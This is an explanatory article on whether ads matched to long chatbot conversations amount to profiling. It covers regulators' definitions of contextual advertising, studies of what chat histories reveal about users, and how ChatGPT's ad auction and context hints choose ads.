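# When ads matched to a long chatbot conversation amount to profiling

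## Contextual ads, behavioural ads and advertising in chatbots

Since February 2026, people who use ChatGPT for free or on its cheapest plan have seen ads below some of its answers, first in the United States and now in dozens of countries. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, chooses these ads partly based on the current conversation. The advertising industry calls such ads contextual, a label that comes from ads beside web pages and search results. The label has long suggested that the ads intrude little on privacy.

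But a chatbot conversation can run much longer than a search, and people reveal more about themselves in it. Critics argue that an ad matched to a long conversation draws on much the same material as a profile, which is a collection of facts and guesses about one person that a company keeps for use. If they are right, the matching comes close to profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person (legal definitions vary). The companies answer that the conversation stays private and that the ad only matches the current subject.

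### Two ways to choose an ad

A company chooses a contextual ad based on what a person is reading, searching for or discussing now. For example, someone who opens a website about tennis sees an ad for rackets. The next visitor could see the same ad, whoever they are.

A behavioural ad is based on a record of what a person did earlier or elsewhere. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, gave the tennis example and a matching behavioural one in its staff report *Self-Regulatory Principles For Online Behavioral Advertising* (2009). Someone looks up flights to New York on a travel site and buys nothing. Later the same person opens a local newspaper's site to read about the Washington Nationals baseball team, and sees an airline ad for flights from Washington to New York. An advertising network, a company that places ads on many unrelated websites, had left a cookie,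 a small text file, in the person's browser on the travel site. The network read the cookie on the newspaper's site and recognised a likely traveller. In a slightly more elaborate version, the network combines the flight search with the baseball reading and shows an ad that mentions the New York Yankees.

Contextual ads earned a good reputation because they need no memory of the reader. When FTC staff asked for comments on draft principles for behavioural advertising, industry and consumer groups alike urged them to leave contextual ads out. They argued that a reader of a tennis site can see why an ad for rackets is there and probably expects it, and that the advertiser needs no detailed history of the reader. One group of privacy advocates added that an exemption might give companies a reason to store less data. Most people still consider contextual ads the most privacy-friendly way to tailor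 advertising, because the ads are matched to the setting and not the person, according to AdExchanger's *When Does Contextual Targeting Cross The Line Into Something … Else?*, a 2023 column in the advertising trade press.

### The 2009 definition

FTC staff accepted the case for an exemption, but only for a narrow form of contextual advertising. They defined an ad as contextual if it is based only on the one page a person is viewing or on "a single search query", and if the company keeps data about the person's online activities no longer than it takes to deliver the ad or search result.

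By this definition, an ad is contextual only if it is based on a single page visit or query and the company keeps nothing afterwards. Staff wrote that if a company collects and keeps data for later purposes, the practice "does not constitute contextual advertising".

Both conditions are hard to apply to a chatbot. A thread, meaning one continuous chatbot conversation, may run to many messages over many days. That is plainly more than a single query, but less than what the FTC staff contrasted with one, which was tracking a person's activities over time, "including the searches the consumer has conducted". Under that distinction, one search for a hotel is contextual and a stored history of searches is behavioural. Forty questions in one thread about a holiday, its cost and who is coming along fall somewhere between the two, and in 2009 nobody had much reason to decide how to classify them.

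The definition has its own weaknesses. Within days, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, pointed out in *Neither a Retreat Nor an Imprimatur* that the condition about keeping data appears in the staff's discussion but not in the principles themselves, which require only a single visit or a single query. The principles were also only guidelines for industry self-regulation and created no new legal duties.

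The staff also exempted "first party" behavioural advertising, in which a website uses its own records of a visitor to choose ads on its own pages and shares no data with third parties. An example is an online bookshop that recommends travel books to someone who has bought them before. Staff reasoned that customers understand such recommendations, can take their business elsewhere, and run less risk that the data will end up in the wrong hands. In 2009, a chatbot company could have claimed this exemption for behavioural ads based on a user's old conversations. It would have lost the exemption if it shared the data with others for behavioural advertising.

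The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, defined contextual advertising more broadly. Its *Self-Regulatory Principles for Online Behavioral Advertising* (2009) counted as contextual any ad based on a page's content, a search query or the user's behaviour at the time. That wording would cover a whole chatbot conversation, but also much else, such as the ads that Uber, the taxi app, sells based on where a passenger is heading. The head of Uber's ads business told AdExchanger that "contextual" was a better way to think of these ads than targeting individual users. The AdExchanger column concluded that contextual advertising has no standard definition, that most privacy laws do not supply one, and that the FTC's wording is "quaint" by current standards.

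The FTC wording is a good test, even if it seems dated, because its two conditions reflect why people trusted contextual ads. An ad that meets both can reveal very little about anyone. If it fails one, it may still be harmless, but it has to be justified on other grounds.

### From search ads to chatbot ads

Chatbot ads are most similar to search ads. An advertiser gives a search engine a list of keywords and says what it is willing to pay for a click. When a person types a query, the engine runs an automatic auction among the ads whose keywords fit it, usually considering both the bid and the ad's likely relevance. The winning ads appear with the results, and the advertiser generally pays only if the person clicks. Search ads are the standard example of query-matched ads, which are contextual ads that fit what the user has typed.

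The engine doesn't need to identify the user at any point in that sequence, but it may still keep the query afterwards. The FTC staff recalled that in 2006 AOL, an internet provider with its own search service, had published supposedly anonymous records of its subscribers' online activities, some of which could be tied to particular people. Subscribers were surprised that the company had stored the records. Search advertising often failed the no-retention condition even when it met the single-query one.

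Chatbots change what ads are matched to. An ad system can match the query "pool vacuum cleaners" by keyword, but a long question about why a pool keeps turning green contains no product name, so the system has to infer which products might be relevant.

ChatGPT is the largest and best-documented case. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, initially with logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. Its launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), gives the mild example of someone researching recipes, who may see ads for meal kits or grocery delivery. OpenAI shows no ads on more expensive plans, in temporary chats, or to people who say they are under 18 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. That estimate is based partly on the general topics a person discusses, according to OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*. Users on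 the Free plan can refuse all ads if they accept fewer messages and features.

The ads are labelled and appear below an answer, separate from its text. OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. The company keeps ads away from conversations on sensitive subjects, including personal health, mental health and politics.

After the United States, ChatGPT ads expanded to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by 11 August they had reached the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. On 21 October OpenAI added 26 countries, bringing the total to 89, and reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). In September, less than 200 days after they began, the ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT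 Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026).

One feature of the system matters for everything that follows. Users have a personalisation setting, a switch that decides whether past chats, memory and ad history may help choose their ads. With the switch on, some of the ads are behavioural under the definitions above, since they draw on a record of earlier conversations. With it off, OpenAI still uses the current thread. The dispute over the word "contextual" is really about this second situation. (In the European Economic Area and Switzerland, OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads at all.)

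Google sells ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, and markets them as "contextual", as Tech Brew's *Did you mean* (2026) noted in January. In October it announced ads on follow-up questions for users in the United States, and AI Mode ads generally for ten more countries (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*). Such an ad can match the query directly or draw on both the question and the AI's answer, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode To 10+ Countries, Adds Multiturn Ads* (2026). According to Google's help text, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews* (2026), advertisers who bid on exact keywords or phrases can reach people whose query shows direct commercial intent, but not people with broad, exploratory questions. For those questions, Google uses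 what it calls contextual matching. Google therefore applies the word "contextual" to the matching that goes beyond the old search ad.

Google is also testing ads for users who connect services such as Gmail and Google Photos to AI Mode. Summaries and inferences from the connected apps may help choose those ads, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*. An inference here is a guess about a person based on data that does not state the fact outright. Google says it will not base ads directly on a user's inbox or photo library.

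Google's separate chatbot app, Gemini, has no ads so far. Shrivastava (2026) reports in *Google is now open to exploring inclusion of ads in Gemini app* that Google denied any plans for them in December 2025, but that an executive said on its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026 that the company was open to the idea. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism has since found a Google DeepMind job advertisement that points to systems for spotting commercial opportunities in users' conversations. Dosi (2026) reports in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* that there is no launch date.

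Microsoft has placed search ads in its Copilot chatbot since the product was called Bing Chat, and in 2024 it was preparing a feature that would take account of the whole session and not just the latest prompt, according to *From chatbots to adbots* by the campaign group Privacy International.

Meta, by contrast, announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to help choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. A conversation therefore affects ads shown later and elsewhere, which makes them behavioural ads under any of the definitions above. This makes Meta's case easier to classify than OpenAI's.

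### The argument and the companies' answer

The case that contextual chatbot ads amount to profiling has four steps.

1. A thread reveals a great deal. Privacy International lists things people might mention in passing: their children's names when they want gift ideas, a divorce, a depression. Health, work and taste in films can all end up in a single chat log, where an older advertising network had to piece them together from many websites.
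2. The ad system reads the thread. By OpenAI's own account the system considers the "context and intent" of the current conversation, and intent is something it has to infer.
3. A click gives part of this away. If an advertiser has aimed its ad at people who are discussing a certain need, it can guess that a visitor who arrives through that ad has been discussing it.
4. Records remain. OpenAI keeps a history of the ads a person has seen or interacted with, and of the topics it used to choose them, unless the user deletes it.

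Any one of these steps can fail while the others hold. If a company erased everything as soon as it had shown an ad, the point about records would no longer apply, but the points about the thread and the system that reads it still would. If nobody clicked on the ads, no information would reach advertisers through clicks, but the company would still have drawn its inferences.

The companies say that the conversation stays with them and that the advertiser learns nothing about the individual. OpenAI states that it never sells user data to advertisers and never gives them a user's chats, memories, name, email address or IP address. They get only totals, it says, such as how many people saw or clicked an ad. It also says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that users can switch off personalisation or delete their ad data. On this account, an ad matched to the current thread is a search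 ad with a longer query, since it is chosen to fit what the person wants now.

OpenAI's assurances mostly concern what advertisers receive, so if they hold, they largely address the worry about clicks. But critics are at least as concerned with what OpenAI itself can infer from a conversation and how long it keeps those inferences, and limiting what advertisers receive does not resolve that concern.

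## What a long conversation reveals about a person

The critics start by claiming that a company can learn as much about someone from one conversation as from a profile built up over months. There is good evidence that a person's whole chat history can reveal this much. The evidence for a single thread is thinner, and how much a thread reveals depends heavily on its topic. The difference matters because studies of whole histories apply fairly directly to ads chosen with the personalisation setting on, but much less to ads chosen with it off.

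People tell a chatbot some facts about themselves outright, such as the degree they are studying for. Their messages also let a company guess facts they never mentioned. For example, someone who asks how to register to vote for the first time is probably young. Researchers have to measure statements and guesses separately, because a company could delete every outright statement and still be able to guess.

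### What people state outright

EU law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds on them. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, paid 300 people in the United States and four European countries to request their ChatGPT histories and donate them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then checked about 135,000 conversations for personal data as EU law defines it, which includes names, locations, health and religion. It found some in 35% of conversations. The share was 51% for conversations about health, and also above half for mental health, job searches and email drafting. People often give personal details simply because the task needs them, as in job searches and email drafting. GPT-4o's labels were right about 79% of the time in a test against human readers, so these figures are estimates.

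A larger study, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026), collected complete ChatGPT histories from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. The participants had sent 1,242,109 messages. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta that anyone can download, flagged 428,865 of them (34.5%) as containing personal information and sorted those into twenty categories. The table shows some of these categories, and its last column converts the published shares into shares of all messages.

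| Category | Share of flagged messages | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.1% | 8.7% |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.7% | 6.5% |
| Mental state, personality, mood | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| Location and mobility | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Wealth and salary | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Physical health | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Age | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Mental health | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Gender | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Health and money, the subjects that worry critics most, make up a small part of the total, but the messages add up over a long history. At these rates, someone who had sent a thousand messages would have sent about twenty about money, thirteen about physical health and five about mental health. The disclosures also continued throughout donors' histories, with the first half holding 52% of the flagged messages on average.

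The 34.5% figure is rough. Llama was instructed to assume that users were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise, so a question on behalf of a sick friend could count as the user's own illness. Minor details also counted, such as a remark about blocking ads in the Firefox browser, which was classed as "lifestyle and habits".

The paper is also inconsistent about how the flagging worked. In one place, Llama checks every message against the twenty categories, but in another it sorts only the messages already caught by a narrower filter, which looked for statements of age, gender, family role, religion or background. A filter that narrow seems unlikely to have caught a third of all messages. Karnam and colleagues, with different donors and a different definition, found personal data in 22% of exchanges.

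### Why people tell a chatbot more than a search box

People have little reason to explain themselves to a search engine. Someone who wants a pushchair types "lightweight pushchair". The same person might tell a chatbot that the pushchair has to fit in a small lift, that it can't cost more than £150, that the baby is due in March, and that one parent cannot lift much after an operation. These details improve the answer, but the company also learns about the person's home, budget, family and health.

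Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found this pattern in real conversations. They gathered 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in the same four countries, and one of them read 400 that a classifier had labelled as mostly feelings or reflections. Very few were purely emotional. Nearly all contained a request, and the personal details made it specific. One person listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. A Nigerian user asked what to do after paying a large sum to an online seller who then stopped replying. A search engine can explain what a medicine does, but it can't do much with the symptoms and fear that go with the question. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that people learned to be brief when using search engines, which limited what advertisers could learn about them, and that they are now learning to say more when using chatbots.

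A chatbot's answer can also end with a question or a suggestion. Karnam and colleagues found that when ChatGPT's answers ended this way, about 60% of the conversations in which the user responded to the prompt contained personal data, compared with about 40% of those in which the user ignored it. Users responded to such prompts in about 11% of conversations before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and in almost 50% afterwards. This does not prove that the prompts cause people to disclose more. Conversations in which people respond to them also tend to be longer, which leaves more room for personal details, and people may respond more readily when they already want to talk.

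The setting probably matters too. *Advertisement, Privacy, and Intimacy* (2025), an essay published before ChatGPT had ads, argues that a one-to-one chat feels private, unlike a public post, and resembles a session with a counsellor. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adds that people upload documents, images and recordings as well as typing. Neither source measured the effect. The donated histories provide a little evidence, since users disclosed personal data in 26% of exchanges when ChatGPT wrote in a human-like way and in 20% when it did not.

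People seem to open up more to chatbots as they gain experience. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared each long-term user's first three active months with the last three, and the share of expressive conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points. The share itself is less certain than the fact that it rose, because a human reader agreed with only about a third of the classifier's "expressive" labels. The data also don't show whether users learned that giving context gets better answers or whether newer models prompt them to share more.

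### What a model can guess from a whole history

To separate guesses from what donors had said about themselves, Zaman and Garimella first used Llama to check every message and remove any in which the writer stated an age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, for example with the words "as a single mother". They also dropped donors with ten or fewer messages, which left 1,057 people.

The remaining messages could still mention a job, a hobby or a local currency. They may also have contained place names. The paper's introduction describes software that removed place names, but according to its methods section, the researchers used this software only to count disclosures, not to exclude anyone from the test.

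Llama then guessed each person's age bracket, gender and country from the first 5% of their remaining messages, taken in order. It guessed again from the first 10%, then 15%, and so on up to the full history. This growing-prefix test shows how much of a person's history it takes to guess these traits. With twenty steps, three traits and 1,057 people, the test produced about 63,000 guesses.

The researchers scored the guesses with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's guesses for a group that were right. Recall is the share of the group's members whom the model identified. The formula is

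F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the result runs from 0 to 1. For example, when Llama answered "Pakistan" it was right 98% of the time, but it identified only 53% of the Pakistani donors, so its F1 for Pakistan was 0.69. The overall scores below are averages that give larger groups more weight. The simpler classifier in the table is a program that the researchers trained on word frequencies, writing style and topics.

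| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Simpler classifier | Llama, first 5% of history | Llama, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The country score is the most impressive but probably the least useful to an ad system. A chatbot company can already estimate a user's country from the IP address, and writing in Brazilian Portuguese more or less reveals it. Llama clearly beat the alternatives at inferring gender, but it barely beat the simpler classifier at inferring age, even with the full history.

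How early the guesses became good matters more for single threads. The donors had sent at most about 1,175 messages each on average, so the first 5% of an average donor's history is about sixty messages or fewer. Most threads are shorter than that, but a long one can reach it. More messages did not always improve the guesses. Llama placed 94% of Brazilians correctly after a quarter of their history but only 81% after all of it.

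Many of the errors followed stereotypes. The researchers read 600 of the short explanations that Llama gave with its guesses and found four recurring assumptions: that people who discuss technical topics are men, that people with technical skill are Westerners, that people who write fluent English are American, and that people with up-to-date interests are young. A model's explanation is not always a true account of how it reached an answer, but the mistakes fit these assumptions. Llama mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, but only 56 of the 697 men for women. Of the 124 guesses that named a country outside the four, 113 named the United States or Britain. Llama put none of the 59 donors aged 45 or over in the right age bracket, even when given their full histories.

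It would be a mistake to find this reassuring. A wrong guess is still part of a profile, and a company can act on it as easily as on a right one. A software engineer whom the system takes for a man will see ads chosen for men, and may never learn why. Zaman and Garimella conclude that the harm takes two forms: people who fit the model's assumptions lose privacy, and people who don't fit them get misdescribed. (How far privacy law covers guesses, as opposed to data that people hand over, is disputed.)

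The study has other limits. Its donors were younger, more fluent in English and more comfortable with technology than most people in their countries. It tested a single model, and newer ones may guess better. It also measured what a model could infer, which may differ from what any company's ad system infers.

### Chat histories compared with search histories

Companies have used search and viewing histories to choose ads for two decades, so these histories are a natural baseline for comparison with chatbot conversations. In Zaman and Garimella's study, 212 Indian donors provided their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories as well as their chatbot conversations. The researchers used Llama to guess six traits from each of the four records separately. The table gives the F1 scores, with the best in each row in bold.

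| Trait | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube videos watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | **0.54** | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Education | **0.78** | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Voting preference | **0.52** | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | **0.83** | 0.72 |
| Gender | 0.88 | **0.90** | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | **0.62** | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Chat was best for guessing age, education and voting preference, which people tend to reveal when they describe their situation at length. Search was best for gender, religion and income. People search YouTube for prayers and rituals by name, and Google for skincare or motorcycle parts they want to buy. Income was still hard to guess from any record, partly because well-off people search for ordinary things too.

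With only 212 donors, the small gaps mean little. The gender scores also look better than they are, because 174 of the donors were men and a program that called everyone a man would have scored about 0.74.

On this evidence, a chat history reveals about as much as a search history, though about somewhat different things. Search histories are very revealing. In 2006, AOL published some 20 million searches made by about 650,000 people over three months, replacing each name with a number. Within days, the New York Times reporters Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller had traced number 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn and for several people called Arnold.

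She had also looked up hand tremors, dry mouth and "bipolar". A reader of the log would have concluded she was ill, but she told the reporters she often looked up medical conditions for her friends. Twenty years later, Llama's instructions would have led to the same wrong conclusion.

When ChatGPT's ad system draws on past chats, it has material at least comparable to what behavioural advertising has always used. The case is harder to judge when the system uses only the current conversation.

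### What one thread reveals

Listing someone's traits from one conversation takes very little engineering. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), a paper on how chatbots adapt to their users, includes a prompt of about a page that does it. The prompt instructs a model to list as many of the user's lasting traits as it can find, including ones the user only implied, and to give a reason and a confidence score for each. Traits the user stated get a score near 1, and speculative ones get 0.1 to 0.3.

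*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate such a list can be. The researchers took 240 anonymous profiles from a US government health survey and had one language model play each person in a chat about feeling low, while a second model played a supportive chatbot. They told the first model to treat personal information as private and to stay vague about anything sensitive. The second model, which never saw the profile, then read the whole transcript and tried to fill in 21 facts about the person, such as age, occupation, marital status and history of counselling. The researchers checked its answers against the original profile.

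The conversations averaged twelve messages from the user. The model found enough evidence to guess an average of nine of the 21 facts, and about three-quarters of its first guesses were right. It therefore recovered about seven facts, or a third of the profile, from one fairly short conversation. The researchers also report 41% when the model had three guesses, but that figure is inflated because one of the facts was a distress score with only three possible levels, so three guesses would almost always include the right one.

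The third of personal details that the model recovered was spread very unevenly. Its first guess got the person's mental health conditions right in more than 92% of conversations, age in 41%, occupation in 29%, and income relative to the poverty line in about 1%. A single conversation revealed one part of a person's life in depth but little about the rest. A profile that a company builds over months will usually be broader, though it may never contain anything as sensitive.

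Longer conversations revealed more, but length explained only about 4% of the variation in how many facts the model could guess, and about 6% in a comparison set of real counselling transcripts. The subject of a conversation seems to matter more than the number of messages. Every simulated chat had at least six messages from the user, so the study can't show what happens in a thread of two or three.

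These conversations were also invented, and a character that one model builds from a profile may be easier for another model to read than a real person. Compared with the counselling transcripts, the simulated users revealed about the same number of facts, but more about mental health and fewer about age, sex and education. OpenAI says it keeps ads away from conversations about mental health, so ChatGPT users shouldn't see any in threads like these. Wang and colleagues did not test threads about holidays or home repairs, which may well reveal less. None of these studies compared one thread with the same person's full history, which is what testing the critics' claim would require.

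### How long threads are

Most chatbot conversations are short. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) counted how often users replied to a chatbot's answer. Among conversations with at least one reply, the average was 6.9 replies in chats that users of ChatGPT and three other chatbots had shared publicly, and 3.3 in WildChat, a collection from a free research chatbot. Including conversations without replies would lower both averages. Karnam and colleagues put the average for all of WildChat at 1.7 exchanges. In *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data*, Deng, Zhao and Huang (2023) found that 28% of an older sample of shared chats ended after one question and one answer, and about two-thirds ended within ten messages.

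The pattern is similar when conversations are measured by amount of text. According to *ThoughtTrace* (2026), nearly 60% of WildChat conversations run to fewer than 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, including the chatbot's answers. The newer conversations collected for the paper are longer, mostly between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens.

A few threads are very long. Some of the shared chats from 2023 passed 700 messages, apparently because people stayed in the same chat when they changed the subject. *PIPPA* (2023) is a dataset of conversations contributed by users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Its median conversation had 10 turns, the mean was 40 and the longest had 11,491. Karnam and colleagues required donors to have at least 100 conversations. Those donors averaged six exchanges per thread, but their average thread spanned 16.6 hours, which suggests that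 some people return to the same thread for days or weeks.

Given these figures, the critics' claim that a conversation equals a profile is plausible only for long threads, and perhaps for medium-length ones on revealing subjects. In a thread of two or three messages, the companies are about right that the ad responds to something like a search query with a few sentences of context. Even a short thread can reveal one very sensitive fact, but not the range of facts that make up a profile.

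Long threads matter more to advertising than their number suggests, though, because ads appear below answers, and a long thread contains many answers. In the data from Karnam and colleagues, threads had a mean of 6.0 exchanges and a standard deviation of 17.8. If one picks an answer at random, the average length of its thread is the mean plus the variance divided by the mean: 6.0 + 17.8² / 6.0, or roughly 59 exchanges. A few huge threads pull that average up, and these donors were heavy users. But if ads can appear below any answer, they will appear in long conversations far more often than a count of threads would suggest.

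## How a chatbot picks an ad to fit a conversation

A long conversation affects the choice of ad only if the ad system uses more than the latest message. OpenAI has published a good deal about the factors it uses to choose ChatGPT ads, but much less about how it weighs them.

In an invented example, someone in the United States asks ChatGPT which used cars under $12,000 are reliable. Over the next week the thread grows to 40 messages, half of them from the user. The user mentions that a baby is due in six weeks, that they will work only three days a week after the birth, and that they are moving in March. Their latest message is "Which of those two has the bigger trunk?"

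### What the advertiser writes

Advertisers organise their ads into ad groups, each built around one product, theme or customer need. OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT Ads* gives the example of a plumber with one group for emergency repairs and another for preventive maintenance. Each ad has a title, a short text, an image and a link to a landing page, the page on the advertiser's website that opens after a click.

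For each ad group, the advertiser can also write context hints, which are plain-language descriptions of when the ads may be relevant. Users don't see these hints. OpenAI suggests describing what the product is, who it helps or when it is useful. It prefers "cushioned everyday running shoes for beginners training for their first 5K" to "running shoes". The longer hint describes a kind of person at a particular moment, which a search keyword like "running shoes" does not. In an earlier version of the guidance, *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT*, OpenAI asked advertisers for conversation themes, user needs and situations.

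Hints give advertisers less control than keywords do. They help the system estimate how relevant an ad is, but an advertiser can't use them to demand particular conversations or audiences. A car dealer could write "roomy used cars for couples expecting a baby", and OpenAI's system would decide which conversations fit. The dealer never selects expectant parents, but the hint only helps if the system can recognise them from what they have typed.

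Advertisers have some firmer controls. They can limit a campaign to a country, a region or a US media market, according to OpenAI's developer documentation, and they can upload lists of customers to include or exclude. OpenAI reviews every ad before it runs, mostly with automated systems and usually within a few minutes.

### Scoring and the auction

ChatGPT's ad system scores eligible ads against the conversation. OpenAI tells advertisers that the system considers the conversation's context and intent (what the user is trying to get done), along with each ad's title, text, landing page and hints. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses a custom language model to interpret intent across several messages, run the auction and serve the ad.

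The system has to use some earlier messages. "Which of those two has the bigger trunk?" doesn't name a car, so the system needs at least the previous few messages to identify the subject. It doesn't need the details about the baby or the shorter working week. OpenAI hasn't published how far back the system reads or how much weight it gives older messages. But OpenAI promotes the "richer context" that people share in ChatGPT as an advantage over keywords, which suggests that the system uses more than the minimum.

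The relevance scores then go into an auction. OpenAI describes it as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction but gives no formula. On the usual reading, which a vendor's guide for advertisers follows (Inkboard's *What Context Hints Actually Are (and Why They Replaced Keywords)*), the system multiplies each advertiser's maximum bid by the ad's relevance. The ad with the highest result wins, and its advertiser pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up:

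price per click = (runner-up's bid × runner-up's relevance) / winner's relevance

Suppose three ads compete for the space below the answer about trunks. Their bids are within the $3 to $5 per click that OpenAI recommends as a starting point, and their relevance scores are invented.

| Ad | Maximum bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used-car marketplace | $4.50 | 0.6 | 2.70 |
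| Car-loan company | $5.00 | 0.5 | 2.50 |
| Child-seat shop | $3.00 | 0.8 | 2.40 |

The marketplace wins, although the loan company bid more. If the user clicks, the marketplace pays 2.50 / 0.6, or about $4.17.

Now suppose the loan company adds the hint "car loans for households whose income is about to fall". The system connects this with the three-day week and raises the ad's relevance from 0.5 to 0.9. The loan company's result is now 4.50, so it wins without raising its bid. It pays 2.70 / 0.9 = $3.00 for a click, which is less than the marketplace would have paid. Under this formula, advertisers gain by describing people's circumstances accurately, as long as the system can find those circumstances in the thread.

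OpenAI says it selects ads based on "expected relevance and outcomes", and advertisers can ask it to aim for clicks or purchases. To do that, the system has to predict to some extent what a user will do, as well as recognise the subject of the conversation. OpenAI has also become more explicit about the role of money. In February, it told users that it would show the most relevant advertiser first, but its help page now lists both relevance and bids as factors.

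### What the personalisation setting changes

OpenAI's help page for users lists the signals that may count under each setting.

| Signal | Setting on | Setting off |
|---|---|---|
| What the user discusses in the current thread | Yes | Yes |
| General location and language | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT's personalised replies in the current thread | Yes | Not listed |
| Other threads and memory | Yes, unless the user switches them off separately | No |
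| Ad history and stored topics | Yes | No |

Turning the setting off therefore removes a lot, but nothing the user has written in the current thread. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, describes the ads as picked from the current conversation topic, which is probably what many users would expect. OpenAI's wording is broader: it refers to the context of the whole current thread. In the example, the current topic is trunk space, but the thread also contains the baby, the working hours and the move.

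It is less clear whether the ad system uses ChatGPT's own replies. ChatGPT's memory is separate from ad personalisation, so a user can refuse personalised ads and still get answers shaped by old conversations. Suppose the user mentioned last spring that they have a two-year-old, and ChatGPT uses that memory in the used-car thread to point out that both cars have room for two child seats. If the ad system uses that reply, it gets information about the older child from a conversation it was not supposed to use.

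OpenAI lists personalised replies as a signal only when the setting is on, which implies that it leaves them out when the setting is off, but it hasn't explained how. The system could ignore all of ChatGPT's replies, or it could try to remove only the ones that memory has shaped. The second option would be hard when a single reply mixes remembered facts with general advice.

Even a perfect filter on the chatbot's replies would miss what the user writes next. If the user answers "Good, both seats have to fit in the back", they have now referred to the older child themselves, and that counts towards the choice of ad under either setting. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Turning off both memory and ad personalisation should prevent it.

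A chatbot's replies may affect ad matching in general. In a real case described in *CHO-BENCH* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026), someone asked ChatGPT how to build muscle and got an ad for high-protein meals from HelloFresh, a meal-kit company. The question didn't mention food, but ChatGPT's answer discussed protein. The system may have used the answer, or it may have connected muscle with protein without it.

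### How much context hints affect the ranking

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether hints move an ad up the ranking. OpenAI's ranking system is private, so they built substitutes for it.

The study used questions and ads from five collections. Two consisted of ads that people had recorded in ChatGPT, and the largest paired shopping questions from Reddit with Amazon products. For each ad tested, a language model wrote hints based on the advertiser's website or product details. It followed seven strategies, such as describing the product's features, the kinds of customer who might want it, or the situations where they would use it. An eighth combined all seven.

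A ranking program then ordered the competing ads for each question twice, first using only their titles and texts, and again with hints added for one ad. Everything else stayed the same, so any change in that ad's position came from the hints.

The researchers used two kinds of ranking program. One kind turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score of an ad with hints was

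score = ½ × similarity(question, ad) + ½ × similarity(question, best-matching hint)

and ads without hints were scored on the ad text alone. The other kind was a language model that chose the most relevant hint and then put the ads in order. Across all combinations, the team made 1,195,584 comparisons. The table gives the results for the combined strategy, averaged over the different models.

| Collection | Average position without hints | Places gained with hints | Ranked first without hints | Ranked first with hints |
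|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT ads, United States | 7.28 | 0.96 | 17.8% | 23.8% |
| ChatGPT ads, mainly India | 4.79 | 0.74 | 19.2% | 26.6% |
| Marketing-related prompts | 5.28 | 0.97 | 11.7% | 21.3% |
| Real user questions | 5.43 | 1.09 | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Shopping questions | 5.16 | 1.14 | 12.4% | 26.8% |

An ad typically moved up by about one place, and its chance of coming first rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. More hints helped, but each additional hint helped less. With one pair of models, the average gain on the US ads rose from 1.27 places with three hints to 3.16 with a hundred.

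Hints about customers worked about as well as hints about products, and slightly better on average, by 0.06 of a place. A program can match the hint "people who want to build muscle" to the question "How can I build muscle?" by their similar wording alone, without any guess about the person. The result therefore doesn't show that the programs had worked out who was asking.

The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. The researchers chose the equal weights in the formula, and OpenAI hasn't published its own. The average gain with OpenAI's embedding model was 0.25 places when hints counted for 10% of the score and 1.69 places when they counted for 90%.

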